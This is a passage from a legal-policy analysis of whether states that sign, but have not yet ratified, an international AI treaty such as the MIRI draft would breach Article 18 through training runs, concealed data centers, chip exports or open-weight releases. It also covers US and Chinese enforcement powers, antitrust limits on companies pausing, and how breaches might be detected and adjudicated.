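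Timing would affect how an outsider judged intent. A training run that began months before signature could just be finishing. If a government approved a run five times the size of the treaty's cap a week after signing, it would have trouble giving an innocent explanation.

#### A run expected to automate AI research

Of the three runs, this one has the strongest claim to defeat the MIRI agreement, because it could make the agreement's controls ineffective.

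The agreement holds back AI mainly by limiting training on large numbers of chips and restricting the work of human researchers. A model that could do research itself would get around both restrictions, because merely by running it could discover more efficient training methods without a forbidden training run. Those methods would let small clusters do what previously required large ones, so inspectors watching the large data centers might see nothing wrong.

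Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone creates such a system. Their framework focuses on preventing training, and they expect controls on the use of finished models to be more invasive. They also warn that if capabilities advance too far before an agreement takes effect, verifying that chips serve only permitted purposes "might even become impossible". Impossibility is the traditional test for defeating a treaty, so the interim duty would probably bar the run.

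The conclusion holds only if the expectation was well founded. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. A treaty signed in 2027 could therefore still be awaiting ratification when this question arises. Developers already use AI for parts of their research, so there may be no single run that everyone recognizes as the one that automated it. A developer's internal forecast, or a public announcement that it was building an automated researcher, would be better evidence than a run's FLOP count.

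Under a treaty that only caps FLOP, a training run just below the cap that produces a model able to automate AI research might undermine the cap faster than any giant run, because that research would lead to more capable models at the same scale. But the treaty would permit such a run after entry into force, so Article 18 could hardly prohibit it beforehand, even if the cap was badly chosen.

### Data centers and chips

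#### An openly built data center

The MIRI draft allows large data centers to stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors can monitor them. It also allows new chips in declared facilities. A signatory that openly built an enormous site before the treaty entered into force would therefore be building something the treaty permits.

The site would still worry the other side, because a state with more chips can do more damage if it later abandons the agreement. To limit that danger, the draft lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap annual chip production, but the council would not have this power before entry into force. Building a known site that inspectors can enter later would probably not breach any obligation, since it would not prevent the state from carrying out the treaty.

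#### A concealed data center

Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A secret cluster of 5,000 would fall within the uncertain range. At the utilization they assume, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 150 runs at the MIRI cap.

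Even so, the government could still comply with the treaty later, despite the concealment. It could declare the site after entry into force, within the 120 days the draft allows, and let the inspectors in. Under the narrow test, the building is probably not a breach as long as disclosure remains possible.

Manifest intent is more useful here, though secrecy alone would not prove it. Armies and intelligence agencies hide computing facilities for reasons unrelated to AI treaties, and the draft provides less intrusive inspection methods for sensitive sites. A government would show intent more clearly if it designed a facility to defeat the particular checks in the treaty it had just signed, for instance by disguising the site's power consumption or splitting one working cluster across several addresses so that each part fell below the reporting limit. Scher and colleagues list covert data centers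 among the things governments should avoid even now, because they make an agreement harder to reach. That is policy advice, but it supports the inference that a signatory who built one to evade inspection would be undermining something the treaty depends on.

The same facility would be an even clearer problem under a reporting treaty, whose purpose is to let each government know what the other has. A state that signed such a treaty while building a site it never meant to report would defeat that purpose from the start.

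#### Mass exports of chips to non-signatories

Once in force, the MIRI draft would create a presumption against any sale of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Suppose a signatory sells 100,000 H100s to a non-signatory between signing and entry into force. The buyer has no interim duty and no obligation to admit inspectors. Even if the seller stops exporting on the agreement's first day, it will not recover the chips.

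Selling chips to buyers outside the treaty's monitoring resembles Lauterpacht's example of a state selling off public property before the handover. It also resembles the agreements Rydberg condemns in the case of the International Criminal Court, because the signatory is arranging with other countries to put something beyond the treaty's reach. Scher and colleagues say the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. A large enough sale could therefore do serious harm even if most chips stayed under supervision.

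Several facts could weaken the case. The buyer might join later and register everything, or the shipments might fulfill contracts that predate the signature. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they typically last only a few years. They worry more about manufacturing equipment, which could supply a country with new chips for many years. Selling a complete production line to a government that had refused to sign would therefore be more likely to defeat the agreement than selling finished chips of the same value.

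An export sale would be harder to challenge under a treaty that capped training but had no export rules. The treaty would not forbid the sale itself, so a complaint would need evidence that the exporter was using it to get around the cap, such as a plan to train its own models abroad.

### Model releases

A company that hosts a model keeps the parameters on its own servers, gives customers access over the internet, and can cut that access off. The MIRI draft would let existing services of this kind continue, so offering one between signing and entry into force would not defeat the treaty.

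A stricter text leads to nearly the same result. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The draft expressly requires ratification, so a state that signed it would have the interim duty. The government would have to end the hosted service once the treaty bound it, but could do so by ordering the company to shut the service down. Miotti gives withdrawing online access as an example of how states could stop a dangerous model from spreading.

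Of all the release cases, an open-weight release comes closest to making performance of the treaty impossible, because anyone can download the parameters and keep a copy. Under Miotti's ban on possession, a signatory that released such a model would later have to prohibit copies on an unknown number of computers around the world. It could pass the law, but it could not find all the copies, and many would be outside its territory.

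However, DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, are both above that threshold, and their parameters are already public. Releasing another model of similar ability would add little to a problem that any treaty would already face. Releasing a model far more capable than any already available would add much more.

The MIRI draft accepts that governments cannot stop people from using parameters that are already public, so it tries to prevent large modifications by limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. An open-weight release between signing and entry into force could weaken this control. By the draft's own figures, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would need two years to train a model from scratch up to the main cap but only about 73 days to perform 10^23 FLOP. Someone who had downloaded a powerful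 model could therefore train it past the limit on hardware that nobody had to declare.

An open-weight release could defeat the MIRI agreement if the model was much more capable than those already public and could become dangerous with modest further training. Intent to defeat the agreement would usually be hard to show, because companies routinely publish models for commercial reasons.

If a treaty limited only the size of training runs, releasing a model trained within that limit would not breach it. A reporting treaty might require notice before deployment, but that duty would not begin until the treaty was in force.

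### Does irreversibility decide the cases?

The worst cases so far involve something that a government cannot take back. One might therefore try to replace the competing readings of "defeat" with a single argument:

1. An act defeats a treaty if, and only if, nobody can reverse its effects once the treaty is in force.
2. A government can reverse a training run by deleting the model, a hosted release by ending access, and a concealed data center by admitting inspectors.
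3. Nobody can recall published parameters or recover chips from a country that stays outside the treaty.
4. Open-weight releases and mass exports therefore breach the interim duty, while training runs and data centers do not.

The first premise wrongly treats permanence as both necessary and sufficient for defeating a treaty. The Harvard group thought that building a fortress would defeat a treaty against it, even though a government can demolish a fortress. In the European trade case that Klabbers retells in simplified form, the disputed act was a tariff increase about a week before a trade agreement took effect, and a government can repeal a tariff at any time. Many permanent acts are also harmless. A company that publishes a small translation model can never recall the copies, but no treaty against superintelligence depends on their absence. The premise should at least require that the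 act permanently destroy something the treaty was meant to secure, though it would still not cover reversible acts such as building the fortress.

One objection to the second premise is that knowledge is irreversible too. Engineers who finish a record training run have learned which data, settings and methods work at that scale, and they still know this after the government deletes the model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that could remain known after every copy of the model that led to it was deleted.

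If all permanent knowledge counted, however, every experiment would breach Article 18, including small runs that the treaty would allow, and the duty would be stricter than the treaty itself. The objection therefore has to distinguish between kinds of knowledge according to the treaty's purpose. The MIRI draft restricts research into methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for advanced AI, so a run that revealed such a method would harm something the agreement protects. A treaty that regulated only the size of training runs would give no similar basis for complaint.

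How widely a training method is known also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Governments could interview those people and monitor their later work, as the draft proposes, but they could do little about a method that a company had published online. Publishing an unusually efficient training method might therefore do more lasting damage to the agreement than the large run used to test it.

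The third premise is right about published parameters but only partly right about chips, because chips age and their owners may later join the treaty. It also omits models that automate research. Deleting such a model after six months would not erase the methods it had discovered, so the second premise fails in the case where it matters most.

Irreversibility therefore helps in judging how serious an act is, but it cannot alone settle whether the act defeats the treaty's purpose. That conclusion is easier to support when the loss is more permanent and what is lost is more central to the treaty.

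### Registering chips and other positive duties

Article 18 obliges a state "to refrain from acts", and declining to register chips is an omission. The register of chip clusters in the MIRI draft is due only after entry into force, so before then a signatory has no deadline to meet and no technical body to receive the register. A signatory that did nothing would leave its treaty partners no worse off than at signature.

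The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the view that Article 18 does not require signatories to do preparatory work before a treaty enters into force. The Convention's signatories did have such work to do, but according to Rydberg that obligation came from a separate text that set up a Preparatory Commission. The separate obligation would have been unnecessary if Article 18 had already required the work.

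A government could still breach the duty by actively making registration impossible, for example by destroying the sales records that inspectors would need or by breaking up its clusters and hiding the pieces. Such acts would be much easier to connect to the treaty than an ordinary failure to prepare.

The table applies the readings to a signed agreement like the MIRI draft. All the answers are inferences, since neither Klabbers nor Michie was writing about AI.

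| Case during the gap | Makes performance impossible or pointless | Shows manifest intent (Klabbers) | Breaks a core prohibition (Michie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more run above 10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| A run ten times larger than any before | Probably not, unless tests point to imminent danger | Possibly, if approved just after signature | Yes |
| A run expected to automate AI research | Probably, if the expectation is well founded | Probably, if automation is the stated aim | Yes, if above the cap |
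| An openly built data center | No | No | No |
| A concealed data center | Probably not, while disclosure remains possible | Yes, if designed to evade the treaty's checks | Arguably, because the draft bans concealment |
| Mass export of chips to non-signatories | Possibly, if the buyers are unlikely to join | Possibly, if sales surge after signature | Yes |
| A hosted model that can be withdrawn | No | No | No, but yes under Miotti's draft |
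| An open-weight release above 10^24 FLOP | Possibly, if far more capable than public models | Usually not | Probably not, but yes under Miotti's draft |
| Failure to register chips | No | No | No |

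## Whether governments would have to restrain private AI companies before ratification

Most of the cases above involve a government that itself trains the model, builds the site or sells the chips. But private companies do most frontier training, and Article 18 binds only states. A company's training run could put its government in breach either because the law treats the run as the state's own conduct or because the government breaches its duty by letting the company go ahead.

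### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

International lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). States have never turned this text into a treaty, but courts often apply it as customary law. Four of its 59 articles matter most here:

- Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, armed forces and courts.
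- Article 5 covers outside bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners.
- Article 8 covers private people who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own.

Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Adopting private conduct as the state's own also requires more than approval, so a president who merely congratulated a company on a record training run would not make the state responsible for it. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in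 Tehran after its leaders endorsed the seizure and decided to prolong it.

A training run at a government laboratory is easy to attribute to the state. Contractors operate 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, but the department owns the sites and directs the work, so a run it ordered would count as US conduct under Article 8 even if Article 4 did not apply.

Whether a company with a defense contract is acting for the government depends on what the government ordered. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that sells the Pentagon access to a model it trained for all its customers has trained that model on its own behalf. If the Pentagon specified a new model and paid for the training run, the company would be acting on the government's instructions.

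Signing such a contract is itself an act of the state, whoever carries out the training. The European Union's court considered a comparable act after Malta gave one company an exclusive ferry contract, without inviting other bids, two weeks before joining the EU. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the court, thought that a state would not normally face proceedings for a single act that conflicted with an obligation it was about to take on. Conduct would have to be "far-reaching indeed" to defeat a whole treaty, according to a passage quoted in *Obligation of a State Not to Defeat the Object and Purpose* (Svetlicic, 2015). By that standard, one Pentagon contract for one more large model would probably be lawful, while a contract to automate AI research might not be.

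Subsidies, land and permits do not turn a company's training run into state conduct, just as US money and weapons did not make the contras' conduct that of the United States in Nicaragua. But the decision to grant them is the government's own act. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers. If it leased one after signature, knowing that the tenant planned a run that could defeat the treaty's purpose, a rival could complain about the lease. An ordinary building permit would be a weaker basis for complaint because officials may know nothing about what the developer will train. If a government licensed each run individually, each approval would be a much clearer state act, so a government that regulated its developers closely would be more exposed to complaints than one that left them alone.

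The remaining case is a purely commercial training run, on private hardware, with private money and no permit specific to the training. None of the four articles attributes such a run to the state, so a complaint would have to rest on the government's failure to stop it.

### Whether failing to stop a company is an "act"

In the law of state responsibility, an "act" can be an omission. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the French text uses *fait* instead of *acte* because wrongfulness often results from omissions. English has no exact equivalent, so the English text uses "act", with an explanation that the term includes omissions.

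This does not settle what Article 18 means, because the same commentary explains that the articles leave the content of each obligation to other rules. If a treaty requires a state to do something, doing nothing can be a wrongful act. Article 18 only requires a state to refrain. On the ordinary meaning of that word, a government that takes no action against private AI companies has refrained, just as it has when it fails to register chips.

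Svetlicic reads the article as requiring abstention "at first sight". He cites Tariq Hassan, who contrasted this prohibition with the positive duty to perform a treaty once it is in force. But Svetlicic allows that a state might exceptionally have to preserve something until the treaty takes effect. His example comes from Roberto Ago, a member of the International Law Commission, who described a treaty on returning works of art. A state that let the works rot before handing them over would have defeated the treaty by neglect.

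The government already holds the specific paintings it would have to deliver under the treaty. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement to surrender a stock of chips that the government holds. A duty to look after that stock is much narrower than a duty to police every private data center in the country.

A 2003 arbitration award offers some support for a wider duty. The tribunal, hearing a Spanish company's claim over a hazardous waste landfill in Mexico, said that Article 18 covers "merely negligent" conduct as well as intentional acts. On that reading, a government that carelessly allowed a dangerous training run might be in breach. But the dispute concerned measures taken by Mexican authorities themselves, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether a state must restrain private companies.

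The drafting history also suggests that carelessness alone would not make a state liable. In the United Nations' *19th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968), the official record of a day's debate on the draft article, the American delegate complained that "tending to" frustrate a treaty did not convey intent. He preferred an earlier draft that said "calculated to frustrate". The Dutch delegate called intention essential to good faith. Intent is difficult to infer from inaction, since a government may have failed to stop a training run because it lacked the power, the information or the votes.

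EU law distinguishes acts from omissions in a similar situation. Member states get a fixed period to write each new EU directive into national law. In a 1997 case that Gragl and Fitzmaurice cite, the EU's court held that states could not be faulted for failing to adopt the required measures before the deadline. Until then, however, they had to refrain from measures liable to seriously compromise the directive's intended result. On that approach, a signatory of an AI treaty could wait to ban large private training runs, but it could not repeal an existing restriction to let companies advance faster.

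### Due diligence

International law sometimes requires states to restrain private conduct. The standard is due diligence, which means a government must make a serious effort with the means it has but does not have to guarantee success. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it had not committed the genocide itself.

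The Bosnian Genocide and Corfu Channel judgments both relied on an obligation that already bound the state. The Genocide Convention expressly requires prevention, and Corfu Channel concerned Albania's duty not to let its territory be used against other states' rights. Until an AI treaty enters into force, it gives no signatory a right to have foreign companies stay below the treaty's training threshold. Due diligence describes how hard a state must try to meet an existing obligation, so it cannot create a new one.

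A separate customary rule requires states, whether or not they have signed a treaty, to take care that activities on their territory do not cause significant harm abroad. This rule might require a government to act if it knew that a company's run posed a serious risk to people in other countries. Signature could help prove that knowledge, because a government could hardly deny knowing of the danger after signing a text that described such runs as a threat to humanity. As with Article 18, it would be difficult to show that a particular run posed a serious enough risk.

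If Article 18 did oblige governments to stop private training runs, the United States could not use Congress's failure to pass the necessary law as an excuse. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles, domestic law does not decide whether conduct is internationally wrongful. The United States could then be in breach within weeks of the president signing, because only Congress can grant the power to stop the runs. States seem unlikely to have accepted Article 18 on those terms.

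### What a US president could do before ratification

The president can order a halt to the government's own training runs, new defense contracts, leases of federal land and many discretionary subsidies. Article 18 most plainly covers these acts, so a president could meet the clearest part of the duty without new legislation. The president cannot stop private domestic training as easily.

| Existing power | What it allows | Limit over domestic training |
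|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Restricting exports of chips, model parameters and technical knowledge | A run by an American company in an American data center is not an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and a wholly domestic run may involve no foreign interest |
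| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Giving defense orders priority, allocating scarce materials and demanding information from industry | Congress designed it to secure supplies for defense, not to prohibit research |

Export controls could prevent some of the worst cases from the previous section, including mass sales of chips to countries outside the treaty. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted published parameters, so it would not have covered open-weight releases. The law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials could therefore slow domestic work by requiring licenses before foreign employees see advanced training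 methods, though a company could still train models with its American staff.

Emergency economic powers would apply to a training run only if the government could find a foreign interest in it, perhaps through Gulf investors or a foreign customer. Even then, courts might reject this use of the powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, although the act lets the president "regulate" imports.

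President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could support a treaty that required only reporting. To stop training runs, a government lawyer might turn to the act's power to allocate materials and argue that the country needed its advanced chips for defense. In the civilian market, that power covers only scarce and critical materials that are essential to national defense. It would be awkward to tell a court that chips were too scarce for training when the real aim was to prevent the training. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, because Congress had given him no such authority. Congress must also renew most of the act periodically, so a president could not count on having it throughout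 a long gap before ratification.

Congress has not granted the missing power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that, as of December 4, 2026, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but by then the developer could already have done the training run that a treaty was meant to prevent. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the ten months New START took to go from signature to entry into force.

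A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go further and pause advanced AI development altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It has not become law either, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

### The Senate's objection

Even a president with enough statutory power to restrain AI companies would face a constitutional objection. If signature alone obliged the country to stop large training runs, the president could impose the treaty's main burden before asking the Senate for consent. In the nineteenth century, the United States repeatedly had to remind other governments that signing a treaty did not commit it to ratification.

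The law professor Curtis Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, argues that broad duties arising from signature are in tension with the constitutional process for making treaties. He argues that the president's authority to make executive agreements alone is much narrower than the power shared with the Senate, in response to the possible defence that signature could count as a small executive agreement. He would read Article 18 narrowly, as he thinks its drafting history suggests, so that it prohibits only acts that substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty or benefit from it after ratification.

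Bradley thinks a duty this narrow has little relevance to the treaties that raise the worst constitutional problems. An AI treaty could be an exception. Shipping a huge stock of chips beyond the reach of inspectors, or running a government project to automate AI research, might well destroy what the other side hoped to gain from the treaty. But the executive branch can already control chip exports and its own projects, so refraining from these acts takes little power from the Senate. The constitutional problem becomes serious when someone reads the duty as requiring the government to regulate private companies at home.

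*Unratified Treaties and Signatory Obligations* (2019) raises the possibility that the duty also binds within American law. The essay notes that courts have held that customary international law can be binding domestic law, and it counts the duty to protect a treaty's object and purpose as custom. An injunction against a private training run would still be a large step beyond that. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice without legislation, although the United States had ratified the treaties involved. A president would have a weaker case with a treaty that the Senate had not yet approved.

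Governments raised a similar concern when they negotiated Article 18. According to the United Nations record, the British delegate warned at the 1968 meeting that requiring a signatory to take no step contrary to a treaty's text would "severely curtail the sovereign rights of that State". Britain proposed deleting the article. The conference kept it but changed "tending to frustrate" to the stricter "which would defeat".

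### What China could do before ratification

China also separates signature from ratification. Under its constitution and a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the State Council, the country's cabinet, reviews a signed treaty and sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify it. Treaties must go through this process if they conflict with existing Chinese law or if their text calls for ratification. The committee normally meets every two months and seldom resists the leadership, so ratification could be quick, but it is not automatic. China signed the main UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it.

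As written, Chinese AI rules have a gap similar to the American one. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, some of which must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public. They therefore give regulators some control over releases but do not cap training.

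In practice the Chinese state has more ways to stop a training run. It owns the main telecommunications operators and the power grid, approves large energy projects and has Communist Party committees inside many private companies. Officials often issue instructions without publishing a rule. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia designed for China. A company that received a similar instruction about a training run would be unlikely to overturn it in court.

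This power to intervene does not make every Chinese training run an act of the state, because attribution under Article 8 depends, as in the Nicaragua case, on the control a government actually exercised over the conduct. If officials had told a company to train the model, the run would be attributable to China.

### Unequal powers and reciprocity

If Article 18 covers only governments' own acts, both countries have the same formal duty to restrain their officials, and both may leave private developers alone. That duty would not cover most of the activity the treaty addresses, and it would cover even less of it in the United States, whose private companies lead the field.

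A broader duty, to restrain companies as far as existing powers allow, would instead weigh more heavily on China. The Chinese government could quickly order a training run stopped, while the US government could argue that it lacked the power because Congress had not acted. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to reject a rule that froze their own developers but not American ones. They might also doubt the American excuse, given how aggressively US presidents have used economic powers against Chinese companies.

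China could verify American restraint more easily than the United States could verify Chinese restraint. An American halt would probably be a published order, which companies could challenge in open court within days and a judge could suspend. A Chinese halt might consist of private instructions that officials could relax without telling anyone, so the United States would have to trust restraint it could not see. A political agreement to hold back between signing and entry into force would not solve either problem unless the American government first obtained the power to carry out its side.

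### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

A company needs no legal power to pause its own training voluntarily, but competitors who agree to pause together could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects, and they could see an agreement to delay better models as such a deal.

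On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

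Public statements alone are a weak basis for an antitrust claim. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Companies are also legally allowed to lobby together for a treaty or a law, even one that would restrict competition. A signed pledge between companies to halt training runs above a threshold until the Senate voted would be much riskier, because it would be written evidence of an agreement.

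An agreement among AI companies to pause development might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, holding that the antitrust laws do not allow a defense that competition itself is dangerous. Companies that defended a pause on the grounds that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument. Informal White House encouragement would not protect them either, because officials cannot waive the Sherman Act by approving of what companies do.

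In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a new formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but private customers can still sue.

The Defense Production Act offers a more promising route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for the national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to keep companies from training models would be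 new, and the government would have to persuade a court that a pause helps provide for the national defense.

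## Whether the duty could be enforced

A government that could restrain its companies might still choose not to. A rival state would then have to find out what was happening inside that country's data centers, persuade somebody with authority that it breached the interim duty, and respond in a way that left the government worse off than if it had complied. An AI treaty could create institutions for all three tasks, but almost none of them would exist until the treaty entered into force.

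### What a rival could detect

Under the MIRI draft, each party would file a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force and update it every 90 days. If the Executive Council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. Parties would also promise not to hide their activities from each other's satellites and other remote sensors, and to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Signing alone would not commit a state to any of this, so until the treaty entered into force, each government would depend mainly on its own intelligence services.

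Large data centers are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts and a substation that satellites can photograph. A site with 1,000 could still complete a training run at the MIRI cap in 12 days, but it needs only 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building might use. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would find it.

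Sales records could reveal some of the sites that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues propose reviewing several years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. They think even classified government projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Until the treaty enters into force, however, a government can demand records only from companies under its jurisdiction. The United States could require Nvidia, but not Huawei, to disclose its chip sales in China.

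Finding a data center reveals little about what its chips are doing, because from outside, a site that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering users' questions. Electricity use is one possible clue. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand jumps up and down. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 models. A spy with detailed grid data might recognize this pattern, but operators have good reasons to smooth it out, and the pattern would not show how many FLOP the run had used or what the model was for.

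Scher and colleagues expect that reliable checks on chip use will at first require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. Security features built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that an ideal version of these features would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker versions are possible in months. Adding the ideal version to existing chips could take another year or two. New START entered into force ten months after it was signed, and an AI treaty that took as long would be in force before the ideal version was ready.

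Short training runs would also be hard to detect. A site with 100,000 H100s needs less than three hours to reach the MIRI cap, so a satellite that passes once a day could miss the whole run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would keep a million H100s busy for almost four months, but an observer could not distinguish it from the site's usual activity.

Purpose is the hardest thing to detect, and the strongest case for a breach depends on it. A developer's staff know whether it expects a training run to automate AI research, and its internal forecasts record this. To find out, a rival would need a hacked document or an informant, and the informant would have no treaty protection.

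A government that obtained proof of a violation might not want to publish it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had been in force since 1988, but it did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017.

| Conduct during the gap | What a rival could probably learn | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
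| Open-weight release | Nearly everything, since anyone can download and test the model | The developer's motive |
| Mass export of chips | The rough scale, from trade data and company accounts | The final users, and any smuggling |
| A very large data center | Its location, power supply and approximate capacity | What its chips are doing |
| A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s | Perhaps nothing without an informant | Whether it exists |
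| A large training run | Its approximate size, if the developer later releases the model | Its timing, its purpose and any model kept secret |

### Who could decide that a breach had occurred

A few clauses of a treaty apply from the moment negotiators adopt the text, because without them nobody could bring the treaty into force. Under Article 24(4) of the United Nations convention on the law of treaties, these include the clauses on how states consent to be bound, how the treaty enters into force, what reservations states may make, what the depositary does (it keeps the original text and receives the ratifications), and "other matters arising necessarily before the entry into force".

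There is only a weak argument that a treaty's dispute clause covers the interim duty before the treaty enters into force. It relies on Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which provisions on "matters arising necessarily before the entry into force of the treaty" apply once the text is adopted. A dispute over the interim duty can arise only before entry into force, but a treaty can enter into force without anyone settling a dispute over a training run, so the dispute clause is not necessary in the way that the rules on ratification are. Dispute clauses also usually cover disagreements between parties about the treaty's own provisions. Before entry into force, the treaty has no parties, and the duty comes from Article 18 and custom instead of the treaty.

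Even after entry into force, the MIRI draft's procedure would not provide an impartial judge. A party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not resolve the complaint, it would go to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Between signing and entry into force, the two would mainly lack a deadline for answering questions.

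#### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Some states have consented in advance to a broad range of cases by accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. China is not on the United Nations list of these states. The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction for forty years. In January 1985 it announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case over the contra rebels. On October 7 of that year it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance, as *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* recounts.

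The other ways to bring a case to the court look no more promising. The Vienna Convention lets states take only disputes about whether a treaty conflicts with the most fundamental rules of international law, which excludes disputes over Article 18. The United States is also not a party to the convention, and China rejected this clause when it joined. The two governments could agree to submit a particular dispute, but the accused government would have little reason to agree.

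Britain, Japan and India have accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice with various exceptions, so a case between two of them is conceivable. But they could add exceptions before signing an AI treaty. Britain added one in 2017, excluding disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognized nuclear powers also took part.

Enforcing a judgment of the International Court of Justice would fall to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. After the court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on what the interim duty requires. Neither country could veto that request, but the opinion would not be binding.

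#### Opel Austria

According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has decided a case by strictly enforcing the interim duty, and none has held that a state violated Article 18 itself. An early draft for the International Law Commission treated the duty as merely moral. Lawyers now regard it as a legal obligation whose breach makes a state internationally responsible, but courts have done almost nothing to clarify what it means.

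The closest case is *Opel Austria*, which a European Union court decided in 1997. It concerned the agreement on the European Economic Area, which abolished customs duties between the European Communities (now the EU) and several neighbors, including Austria. The Communities deposited the last approval on December 13, 1993, and knew from that day that the agreement would enter into force on January 1, 1994. On December 20 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted a 4.9 percent duty on a type of gearbox made by General Motors Austria. The company sued under its later name, Opel Austria.

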